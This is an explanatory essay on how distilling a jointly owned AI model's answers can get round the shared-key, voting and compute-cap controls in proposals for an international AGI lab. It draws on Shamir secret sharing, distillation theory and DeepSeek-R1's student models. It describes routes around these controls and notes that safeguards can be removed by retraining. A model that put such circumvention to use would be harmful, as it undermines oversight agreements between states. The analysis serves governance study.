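# Distillation and Output Access in a Jointly Controlled AI Project

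## Shared keys over model weights, and training one model on another's answers

Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs of another. It bears on the international control of AI because several proposals would have a group of states build advanced AI in a joint lab that they own and govern under an agreement, and would split the key to the finished model so that no state could take it or run it alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note on building AI that could do nearly all human work, proposes giving each founding member a part of the encrypted model and requiring two thirds of them to agree before anyone could unlock it. The members would still want to use the model they had paid for. A member that is allowed to send the model questions and read its replies has output access, and with enough replies it can try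 to train its own model, which its partners would hold no key to.

### Weights

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it computes these probabilities.

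Model weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone who has them has the model. According to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, the new holder can run the model on private machines, where the developer can't see what it does. The holder can also train it further on new data, compress it or merge it with other models, usually with far less skill and computing power than it takes to train a model from scratch. Further training can remove safeguards such as refusals of dangerous requests, and the developer can't take the weights back. NTIA was writing about developers that publish weights on purpose, but nearly all of this also applies to a thief, or to a member state that seizes the data centre on its soil. RAND, a US research organisation, identified the weights as the critical thing to defend because an attacker who got them would have "nearly unrestrained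 ability to abuse them".

A developer can keep its weights private and sell access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send prompts and get text back. Some customers bypass the model's safeguards with clever prompts, as NTIA points out, but the provider can monitor the traffic and close accounts. It can't do either once someone has downloaded the weights and is running the model themselves.

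### Splitting a key

Encrypting an enormous file leaves only a short key to guard, but it doesn't settle who should hold the key. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir describes a way for a group to hold one together. He starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme instead gives each person a single number.

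Shamir's secret sharing relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general $k$ points determine a curve whose equation has $k$ coefficients. To split a key among $n$ members, a dealer picks a random curve of this kind whose height at zero equals the key, and gives each member a different point on it, other than the one at zero. Any $k$ members can combine their points to reconstruct the curve and read off the key. Any $k-1$ members learn nothing about the key from their points, because each possible key fits those points with exactly one curve, and all those curves are equally likely. To make this exact, Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that values wrap round like the hours on a clock.

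In a toy example, the key is 7, arithmetic is modulo 11, and $k = 2$. The dealer picks the line $7 + 3x$ and gives three members its values at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. The first two members subtract 10 from 2 to get −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so they know the slope is 3. Subtracting 3 from 10 gives them the line's value at $x = 0$, which is the key, 7. The first member alone knows only that the line has the value 10 at $x = 1$. Any of the eleven possible keys would fit that, since a key of 0 would go with a slope of 10, a key of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on.

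The choice of $k$ is as much constitutional as technical. If every member's piece is necessary, each has a veto, and Shamir warns that this can paralyse the group. With nine members and $k = 6$, any six can act and any four can block. Members can also hold different numbers of pieces. In Shamir's example, a company president gets three and each vice-president two, and a treaty could weight its parties in the same way. The dealer can issue fresh pieces for the same key by drawing a new curve, after which nobody can combine an old piece with a new one. The scheme can't protect the key from the dealer, who has seen all of it.

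### Using a locked model

In Shamir's example, a company signs its cheques with a secret digital key. Three executives insert their cards, and a device rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the temporary copy. A joint lab with key control over its weights would do something similar each time it started the model, since turning a prompt into an answer requires the unencrypted weights.

The hardware for this exists. In the design in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the model stays encrypted until the machine passes a cryptographic check of its hardware and software. A separate service then releases the key into an isolated virtual machine, so the building's operator can run the model without being able to read it. The computation inside the virtual machine uses unencrypted weights, according to Irregular, a security company that published a whitepaper on such systems with the AI developer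 Anthropic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses two arrangements that might suit a treaty. One locks the weights to particular chips, though someone with physical access could probably extract a chip's key unless the makers hardened the chip substantially. The other divides the weights between sites, so that a monitored data centre computes a small but essential part of every answer, perhaps a single layer of the network.

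All these designs aim to protect the weights while releasing the model's answers, which are the reason for running it. The comparison with cheques fails here because cryptographers choose signature schemes so that a thousand signed cheques bring a forger no closer to the signing key, and nobody builds language models with that protection. Each answer is a sample of the behaviour that the weights produce, and a member with output access collects these samples by using the service. Shamir's proof about what $k-1$ pieces reveal about a key does not cover what a million answers reveal about a model.

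### From full probabilities to plain text

The term "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to turn a large, slow model into a small one that needed less computation to run. They suspected that the idea had been held back because people identify a model's knowledge with the values of its parameters, and so can't see how to change the model while keeping the knowledge. They proposed thinking of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a quite different set of weights could also produce. Key control relies on the older view, which treats the weights as the thing to guard.

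Their method has a large model, the teacher, produce its full list of probabilities for each example, and trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the list. The wrong answers on it are informative. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot, and such ratios show how the teacher generalises. To make them visible, Hinton and colleagues flatten the list with a "temperature" $T$. If $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for option $i$, its probability becomes

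$$\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and a higher $T$ brings the small probabilities up.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 after ordinary training without regularisation, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's flattened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. Once they had corrected its tendency to predict 3 too rarely, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for other digits had given it enough information about 3s.

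Commercial language model APIs today seldom return those probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that distillation in the 2015 sense isn't possible through such an API, and that what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data, in which a developer collects the stronger model's text and trains another model to predict it. Kim and Rush used an early version of this method in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They had a large translation model translate its training sentences, then trained a small model on the translations. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. *SODA* (2026) still treats this method as the standard baseline for proprietary models. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce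 example answers, in this case ones written by another model.

### The loss function and its minimum

Write $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's. Take a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

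The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to each token the teacher produced, summed over the tokens in each answer and averaged over answers and prompts. The symbol $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the answer before token $t$. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 2015 method reduces to this loss when the full list of probabilities is replaced by one sampled token.

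One token seems a poor substitute for a whole list, but over many answers the draws reveal the list. Fix a prompt and the beginning of an answer. The teacher continues with token $v$ in a share $p(v)$ of cases, so the average loss at that position is

$$-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v) \;=\; -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v) \;+\; \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The first term on the right is the teacher's entropy, the amount of chance in its own choices, and nothing about the student can alter it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student. It can't fall below zero. To see why, use the fact that $\log z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$, with equality only at $z = 1$. Putting $z = q(v)/p(v)$ and averaging over the teacher's choices gives

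$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} \;\le\; \sum_v q(v) - 1 \;\le\; 0$$

(the sums run over tokens that the teacher sometimes produces). So the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only if $q(v) = p(v)$ for every token. The same holds at every position the teacher's answers reach, so the student with the lowest possible loss has exactly the teacher's probabilities there.

Suppose the teacher chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A student that matches these probabilities has an average loss of 0.80. A student that favours the same token too strongly, with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, has a loss of 0.97, and one that gives all three tokens equal probability has a loss of 1.10. Training therefore pushes the student towards the teacher's full set of probabilities, not just its most likely token, even though the student's trainer never sees those probabilities.

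### Where real students fall short

The argument assumes unlimited prompts and answers and lets $q$ be any distribution, whereas a real trainer has a finite amount of text and a particular network.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, distinguish a budget for total queries from a budget for distinct prompts. Repeating a prompt shows more precisely how the teacher handles that prompt, but adds little about subjects the prompts don't cover, and good new prompts take a lot of work to write. Text also reveals fine detail slowly. In the digit experiment, some of the informative probabilities were around one in a million, so a trainer who sees only sampled tokens would need about a million samples to see such a case once. For scale, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts Alpaca, an early collection of teacher answers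 from 2023, at 52,000 prompts and roughly 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, a collection of worked reasoning from 2025, at about 10 billion tokens.

A student's resemblance to its teacher is therefore always relative to a set of prompts. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) defines a student as indistinguishable from its teacher if no judge within a stated budget of queries and computation can tell them apart on a stated range of prompts. In one of Hasan's tests, which used models from Alibaba's Qwen family, another model compared two answers to the same prompt and had to pick the teacher's. Its advantage over guessing fell from 15.8 percentage points before distillation to 8.1 after. The remaining differences were clearest in style and format, on specialist technical questions and on slightly altered prompts. Hasan notes that a medical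 assistant could keep the teacher's main answer but lose the cautions around it. A better judge might have found more differences, so 8.1 points is a lower bound.

A student may also be too small to match its teacher. The loss grows without limit as the student's probability for a token that the teacher does produce approaches zero, so a small network has to spread its probability across the teacher's possible outputs. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes how a student can then settle on an average of several good kinds of answer and capture none of them. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) builds a formula in which the student's loss reaches the teacher's only as the student's size and its training data both go to infinity. The formula also includes a "capacity gap", where a stronger teacher eventually produces a worse student, and *Knowledge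 Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which distillation failed for this reason. These limits may not reassure a joint lab much, because researchers usually study small students to get cheap models, whereas a state can make its student as large as its chips allow.

A student model can fail to match its teacher even when the two are the same size. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to copy teachers of the same design, so a perfect copy was possible. With a small network and many images of digits, teacher and student agreed on over 99% of test images. Agreement was far lower with a larger network and harder images, and giving the student more capacity hardly helped. The researchers attribute much of the gap to optimisation, meaning that training didn't find the matching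 solution even though one existed. Some of the imperfect copies, though, were more accurate than the teacher. Because a poor copy can still be a very capable model, a treaty partner worried about a rival's capabilities should care more about how well the student performs than about how closely it matches the teacher.

Errors can also compound in long answers. During training, the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. One odd token produces text unlike the training examples, which makes another error more likely. In a simplified model of imitation, the expected damage can grow with the square of the answer's length, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers that bound only as an analogy for language models. The usual remedy is to have the student write answers during training and the teacher correct them.

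### Four uses of a teacher

Correction is a different service from supplying answers to copy, and a developer with output access can buy both. Besides supervised fine-tuning, the later stages of training rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks itself and gets a reward when it succeeds. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank that presses for American countermeasures, distinguishes four ways to use a stronger model in this process:

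- The teacher writes example tasks and answers, which go into the student's training data.
- It produces reasoning traces, the step-by-step working before a final answer, from which the student can pick up a method as well as a result.
- It cleans data that the developer already has, by removing duplicates, junk and subtle errors.
- It grades the student's own attempts, and the grades serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

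Grading may be more useful than its place at the end of the list suggests. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a small Qwen student that averaged 15.6% on four sets of competition mathematics problems, against 56.5% for its teacher. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text raised the student's score to 17.3%. Two methods that use the teacher's probabilities raised it to 32.8% and 35.3%. A method that used only the teacher's text, drawing up marking criteria from it and grading the student's attempts, raised it to 45.9%, closing about three quarters of the gap to the teacher. The test covered one student in one subject, and the gain from example answers was unusually small (DeepSeek's distilled models did far better when trained on answers alone). The result is still evidence against assuming that a provider is safe once it withholds the probabilities.

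A teacher model can't take over all of the training, because in reinforcement learning the student has to generate the attempts itself. Interconnects estimates that generating them accounts for most of the compute. A member that wanted to use output access to build a rival model would still need chips, engineers and a decent model to start from.

If the hardware is secure, control of the keys determines who can copy the joint model exactly, run it unobserved, retrain it or remove its safeguards. Output access gives a member none of these powers over the joint model. But the member would have all of them over a student model it trained on the joint model's answers, and that student might do much of the same work.

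## The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal: what shared keys cover and what member access leaves open

In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought published a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill to split an encrypted model among the founding states of a new international body. He calls the body "Intelsat for AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and modelled it on Intelsat, the consortium through which the United States and its partners built an early network of communications satellites. MacAskill describes the note as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication, expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and doesn't plan to take the research further. He adds in a footnote that he has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the note. But it names the members, divides up the votes and ends with a draft treaty in plain English, so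 readers can check what each rule would prevent.

### Votes and keys

The nine founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. The US would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing with the project, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be allocated by ownership share, except that companies would get none.

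Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and how to limit the document that sets out how it should behave. Decrypting the weights would also require six founders to agree. MacAskill wants this requirement to guard against American defection, for example if the US seized the data centres once they had produced AGI. Half of the project's computing power would be on US soil and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches. He suspects the US might refuse the kill switches, and suggests a milder variant in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own.

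The voting rules and the key rules don't quite match. The US can block any major decision, because everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes. But if each founder holds one equal piece of the key, six of the other eight could unlock the weights without the US. Shamir's scheme allows unequal pieces, which could fix this.

A larger problem is that the founders' rule and the split weights appear only in the proposal, not in the draft treaty meant to spell it out. The treaty's only requirement for a major decision is two thirds of the votes, and it doesn't settle how to count companies' shares. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares dropped out of the total, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, and could pass every major decision by itself. To restrain the US, the treaty would need to include both the founders' rule and the split weights.

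### What a member could do

Under the draft, any country in good standing can buy API access to the models the project has opened to customers, even if it hasn't joined. To stay in good standing, a country must not attack members or try to train a very large model of its own without permission. Members get the same access, along with a share of the profits, a say in decisions and the right to buy advanced chips. The treaty would therefore supply members with both answers and chips, two of the main things they need to train a student model.

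The proposal describes the access as "restricted" without defining the restrictions, and the draft has no clause on what a buyer may do with the model's answers. The draft defines a model as secure if even a state's hackers can't steal it and nobody can realistically alter it into an unsafe one. This definition doesn't cover distillation, because training a student model on the answers doesn't involve stealing or altering the original.

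The table shows how the proposal's three main controls apply to five things a member might want to do. It assumes that the hardware is secure and that the final treaty includes the split key.

| Act | Split key | Votes | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Prevents it unless six founders agree | Release is a major decision | Doesn't apply, since copying isn't training |
| Retrain the joint model | Prevents it unless six founders agree | Limits on the model's behaviour are a major decision | Applies only above $10^{27}$ operations |
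| Run an unapproved copy | Prevents anyone from starting one | Deployment is a major decision | Doesn't apply |
| Query a deployed model | No obstacle once the model is running | One vote to deploy it | Doesn't apply |
| Train a student on the answers | No obstacle | No vote needed | Applies only above $10^{27}$ operations |

Copying, retraining and running the model all require unencrypted weights, so the shared key is the main control on all three. A vote wouldn't stop a government that had already decided to break the agreement. The compute cap can't replace the key either, because removing a model's safeguards takes only a little extra training.

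A running model is harder to protect than a stored one, because the founders have already unlocked it and the machines stand on some member's territory. If the protections on the chips failed, the kill switches would be the last resort. It would take six founders to start the model and apparently only one to stop it. But a kill switch is a poor response to a single member that is collecting too many answers, because it cuts off every member and the one collecting would keep the answers it already had.

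The model is useful only if it is easy to query, and six governments couldn't practically approve every question. So the founders use their keys once, to start the model, and its operator then decides who can ask what. The draft's list of major decisions doesn't include prices, quotas or monitoring. If these count as ordinary decisions, the US would settle them with its 52% of the vote. The other founders would then depend on the US to limit American querying, even though the US is probably the member best able to train a large student model.

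### The compute cap

The cap is the only rule in the draft that could stop a member from training a student model. To train a model with more than $10^{27}$ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, members need the project's approval and must accept oversight to verify that the model isn't acquiring a meaningful ability to automate AI research. Below the cap, a member could train a student on the joint model's answers about AI research without approval or oversight.

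A common rule of thumb gives the computation $C$ needed for training as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, or weights, that the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all.

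Take a student the size of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It has 37 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for any one token. Suppose a member fine-tunes such a student on 400 billion tokens of answers. That is four times what MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected from Anthropic's Claude, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The cost is

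$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \approx 8.9 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

or about 11,000 times less than the cap allows. To reach the cap with the same answers, the student would need more than 400 trillion active parameters.

This calculation covers one pass through the answers and leaves out most of what it takes to build a good model. Five passes would take five times as much computation. The student also has to start from a base model that can already read and write, and training one takes far more computation than fine-tuning it. A member could download an open-weight model instead, though it's unclear from the draft whether the computation used to train it would count towards the cap. After fine-tuning, the student would probably need large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task, as Epoch AI points out. Developers also spend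 more on experiments than on their final training runs. A cap on each model wouldn't restrict those experiments unless a single one exceeded it.

Even with the base model included, the total may stay well below the cap. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 250 times less than the cap. Newer and stronger models can also stay below it. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes a disclosure by Anthropic that most of its recent frontier models took no more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including later training, and many took considerably less. backslashN calls this really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A reply points out that the figure covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. Still, a member could train a model as good as many of that year's best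 using a tenth of the compute the cap allows, with or without a teacher.

The cap does more to limit how far a student can catch up with a much larger teacher. MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Epoch AI's essay offers a weak guess that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of computing power, but not a tenfold one, if the student is to match its teacher across a broad range of work. If the joint lab trained a model with $10^{29}$ FLOP, a member that stayed under the cap could use at most a hundredth of that, and distillation probably wouldn't close the gap. The evidence is patchy, though, and distillation saved far more on narrow skills. On one set of mathematics problems, it cut the computation needed by several orders of magnitude. So the cap offers more protection against a general rival to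 the joint model than against a model that is good at one dangerous thing.

The draft lets the project lower the cap as algorithms improve. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggest banning outside training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 would exceed that limit by a factor of four, but the fine-tuning run in the example would still be 11 times below it. A cap low enough to cover the fine-tuning run would be less than a third of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020, which Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Inspectors would then have to monitor a great deal of ordinary commercial and academic work.

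Measuring something other than computation may not help. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before its later training. Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers also comes after pretraining, so a student could improve substantially without any change in its pretraining loss.

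### Central querying, local servers and staff inside the lab

How easily a member can collect answers depends on where the model runs and who operates it. Belfield considers a partnership between the US, its allies and leading AI companies, with the computing clusters in the US and the American government as the main decision-maker. Under one of his two options for sharing the finished model, users in all the participating countries would query it through a central API. He says this lowers the risk that someone will steal or misuse the model. It would also make distillation easier to control, because one operator sees all the traffic and can notice a member that asks for far more than it plausibly needs. The other members would have to trust that operator. Belfield compares the partnership with the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies have limited access and the US comes first, so the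 other members might not have much say over the operator.

Belfield's other option is to send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model to local needs and run their own APIs. Local servers could be faster and more efficient. He likens the arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Inspectors would monitor the licensees, as they do nuclear plants, to prevent them from copying the model or fine-tuning it to have dangerous abilities.

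The comparison works better for weights than for answers. Inspectors can measure how much uranium enters and leaves a power station, and a missing kilogram is evidence of diversion, but a licensee can save a copy of every answer without anything going missing. It wouldn't need to send suspicious queries, because its customers' ordinary work would supply a large and varied set of prompts. Encryption between the customer and the chip could hide that traffic from the licensee, but a government might still require companies on its territory to hand over their records. The partnership would also pass its older chips to licensed bodies in member states, which could use them to train a student model. Belfield's account of the partnership doesn't mention distillation.

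Hausenloy and colleagues would keep the model much further from the member states. Their consortium, MAGIC, would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would have one highly secure site, or at most a small network of labs, and its sensitive systems would be cut off from outside networks. Its scientists would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and face prison if they revealed secrets. They would also agree not to work on similar projects after leaving. *Taking control* (2023), which sets out another version of MAGIC, also calls for an isolated network, security clearances and strict rules on access.

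A scientist seconded from a member state to such a lab might be able to question the model freely, but would have trouble taking the answers home. At about four bytes a token, 400 billion tokens come to 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, so guards searching for stolen weights would also have to look for saved answers. The scientist could more easily carry out knowledge of how the lab trains its models. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that if MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, someone could apply the method to the largest existing ones, so they want the lab to vet its research before sharing it, even with member states.

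Member states would get results, such as a new medicine, after the lab had checked that they were safe to release. The paper assumes that countries would join for the economic benefits and added safety even without access to internal research. A member can't do much distillation with a finished medicine, since it shows very little about how the model answers other questions. But because members of MAGIC would at first get results instead of access to the model, they would have no general-purpose model to use in their own hospitals, ministries and companies.

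*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, also proposes a closed lab. It draws lessons for running one from biosafety level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, and discusses how to keep sensitive information from leaking. The comparison fits a lab that publishes only selected findings. It fits less well if members can query the model, because publishing research on a virus doesn't release the virus, whereas every answer from a language model could be used to train another model.

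A project that belongs to a single state has no partner governments to supply with access. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines one under the direct control of the US government. She recommends a board of technical experts with binding authority over new training runs and over any expansion of what the AI systems are permitted to do. She also recommends preparing plans in case the project's weights are stolen. A joint lab could give a similar board power over members' quotas, instead of leaving them to the largest shareholder.

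A lab that starts out closed may later share its models. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to move from narrow scientific systems to general ones if it can make them safe, and they consider that member states might then deploy these themselves. Neither their paper nor MacAskill's mentions distillation. If member states did deploy a general model, the consortium would face the same distillation problem as "Intelsat for AGI", and the consortium's ban on large outside training runs would be the main obstacle to training a student model.

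## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models: how much a student learns from a teacher's answers

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models trained on R1's answers. These students learned only from text, as a project member with output access would have to, and DeepSeek published their scores and described how it made the training data. But DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it could collect every reasoning trace it wanted, which a joint lab might not allow its members to do.

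### How DeepSeek made the answers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain that the teacher got its own skill mainly from reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program gave each one a reward, for example by comparing its final answer with the correct one. If attempt $i$ earned the reward $r_i$, its "advantage" was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

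so an attempt counted as good only if it beat the average of the model's attempts at the same question. Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek first applied this method to its base model with no example answers at all. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students.

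R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again with a few thousand readable examples and ran a round of reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the base model on a large set of answers and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. DeepSeek used the same large set of answers to train the six students.

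About 600,000 of the 800,000 answers were worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones. Where a simple rule couldn't check a solution, another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed solutions that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 answers covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came largely from the data and methods behind DeepSeek-V3.

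The worked solutions came from a checkpoint, or saved version, that DeepSeek took after the first round of reinforcement learning, not from the finished R1. The checkpoint scored 74.0% on the AIME, against 79.8% for the final model. But DeepSeek discarded the wrong solutions, so the students learned from a more reliable set of answers than the checkpoint normally produced. A member of a joint lab could do the same for problems with known answers, but would find it much harder for legal advice or military planning, where there are no known answers to check against.

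The answers averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. Mathematics and programming accounted for three quarters of the examples and 92% of the tokens. Generating the data took about 5,000 hours of processor time, which would cost $10,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. The whole project took 147,000 hours, not counting the base model.

### Scores by student size

DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta, making two or three passes through the data. It gave them no reinforcement learning, although Guo and colleagues expected that this would have improved them substantially. By the $6ND$ rule, three passes cost the 32-billion-parameter student

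$$3 \times 6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (4.3 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

or about 400,000 times less than the cap in the "Intelsat for AGI" draft, not counting Alibaba's training of the base model.

The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. MATH-500 has competition problems that are easier than the AIME's, GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming contest problems.

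| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
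| GPT-4o (for comparison) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32B student came within about seven points of R1 on the AIME and almost matched the checkpoint that wrote the solutions it was trained on. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) retested the student in *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI's paper on its own open models, and got a similar score, 70.3%. Alibaba's standard Qwen 2.5 model of the same size scored 15.7% in the same tests.

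Smaller students did worse, by an amount that depended on the test. The 1.5B student scored about 44 points lower than the 32B student on the AIME but only about 10 points lower on the easier MATH-500. It still beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but fell well behind it on science and programming. The 7B and 1.5B students also had a head start, because DeepSeek built them on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics. The starting model mattered among the largest students too. The 70B Llama student, more than twice the size of the 32B Qwen student, did slightly worse on the AIME but better on science.

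R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the 32B student does nearly as much computation per token as its teacher. The student has far fewer parameters in which to store knowledge, which may be why it fell further behind R1 on GPQA, a test of knowledge as well as reasoning, than on MATH-500.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn as much without a teacher, and found that training on the teacher's answers worked better and used far less computation. For the test, it trained the 32B Qwen base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on problems in mathematics, programming and science. This model scored 47.0% on the AIME, against 72.6% for the student that had learned from the teacher's answers. It scored 55.0% against the student's 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, and 40.2% against 57.2%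 on LiveCodeBench.

Even smaller models gained little from reinforcement learning. In early trials on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME, because the models started repeating themselves as their answers got longer. A later run on an older 7B Qwen mathematics model did better, scoring 22.3% against 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version, but this was still far below the 7B student's 55.5%.

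The comparison would probably come out differently for a state with a strong base model. R1-Zero began with a base about twenty times larger than the 32B Qwen model and reached 77.9% on the AIME without copying anyone's answers, so a teacher could have added little on that test. Guo and colleagues say it may have had indirect help, because the web pages in the base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they didn't add any on purpose. They conclude that distillation is the economical way to improve a small model, but that going beyond the best existing models may still take a stronger base and more reinforcement learning.

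### The imitation models of 2023

Two years earlier, copying answers had looked much less promising. After ChatGPT's release, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its replies and announced that they had nearly caught up. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the idea by fine-tuning base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online.

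People who compared the answers without knowing which was which rated about 70% of the imitation's as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on a set of factual questions, a 13B model's score fell from 20 to 15 after it was trained on the conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. Tests of programming and general knowledge showed no improvement either. The imitations had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time, and the imitation with the most training data did so 81%. In one example, the best imitation explained a technical method with the same confident tone and layout as ChatGPT but got the content completely wrong.

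Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling the factual test, and training on them raised the 13B model's score from 20 to 27, closing nearly two thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. They concluded that matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks would require either a better base model or a far larger and more varied collection of answers. They also pointed out that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy how the other's model behaves. The states most likely to found a joint lab have AI industries of their own, so they might be in that position.

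### What reasoning traces added

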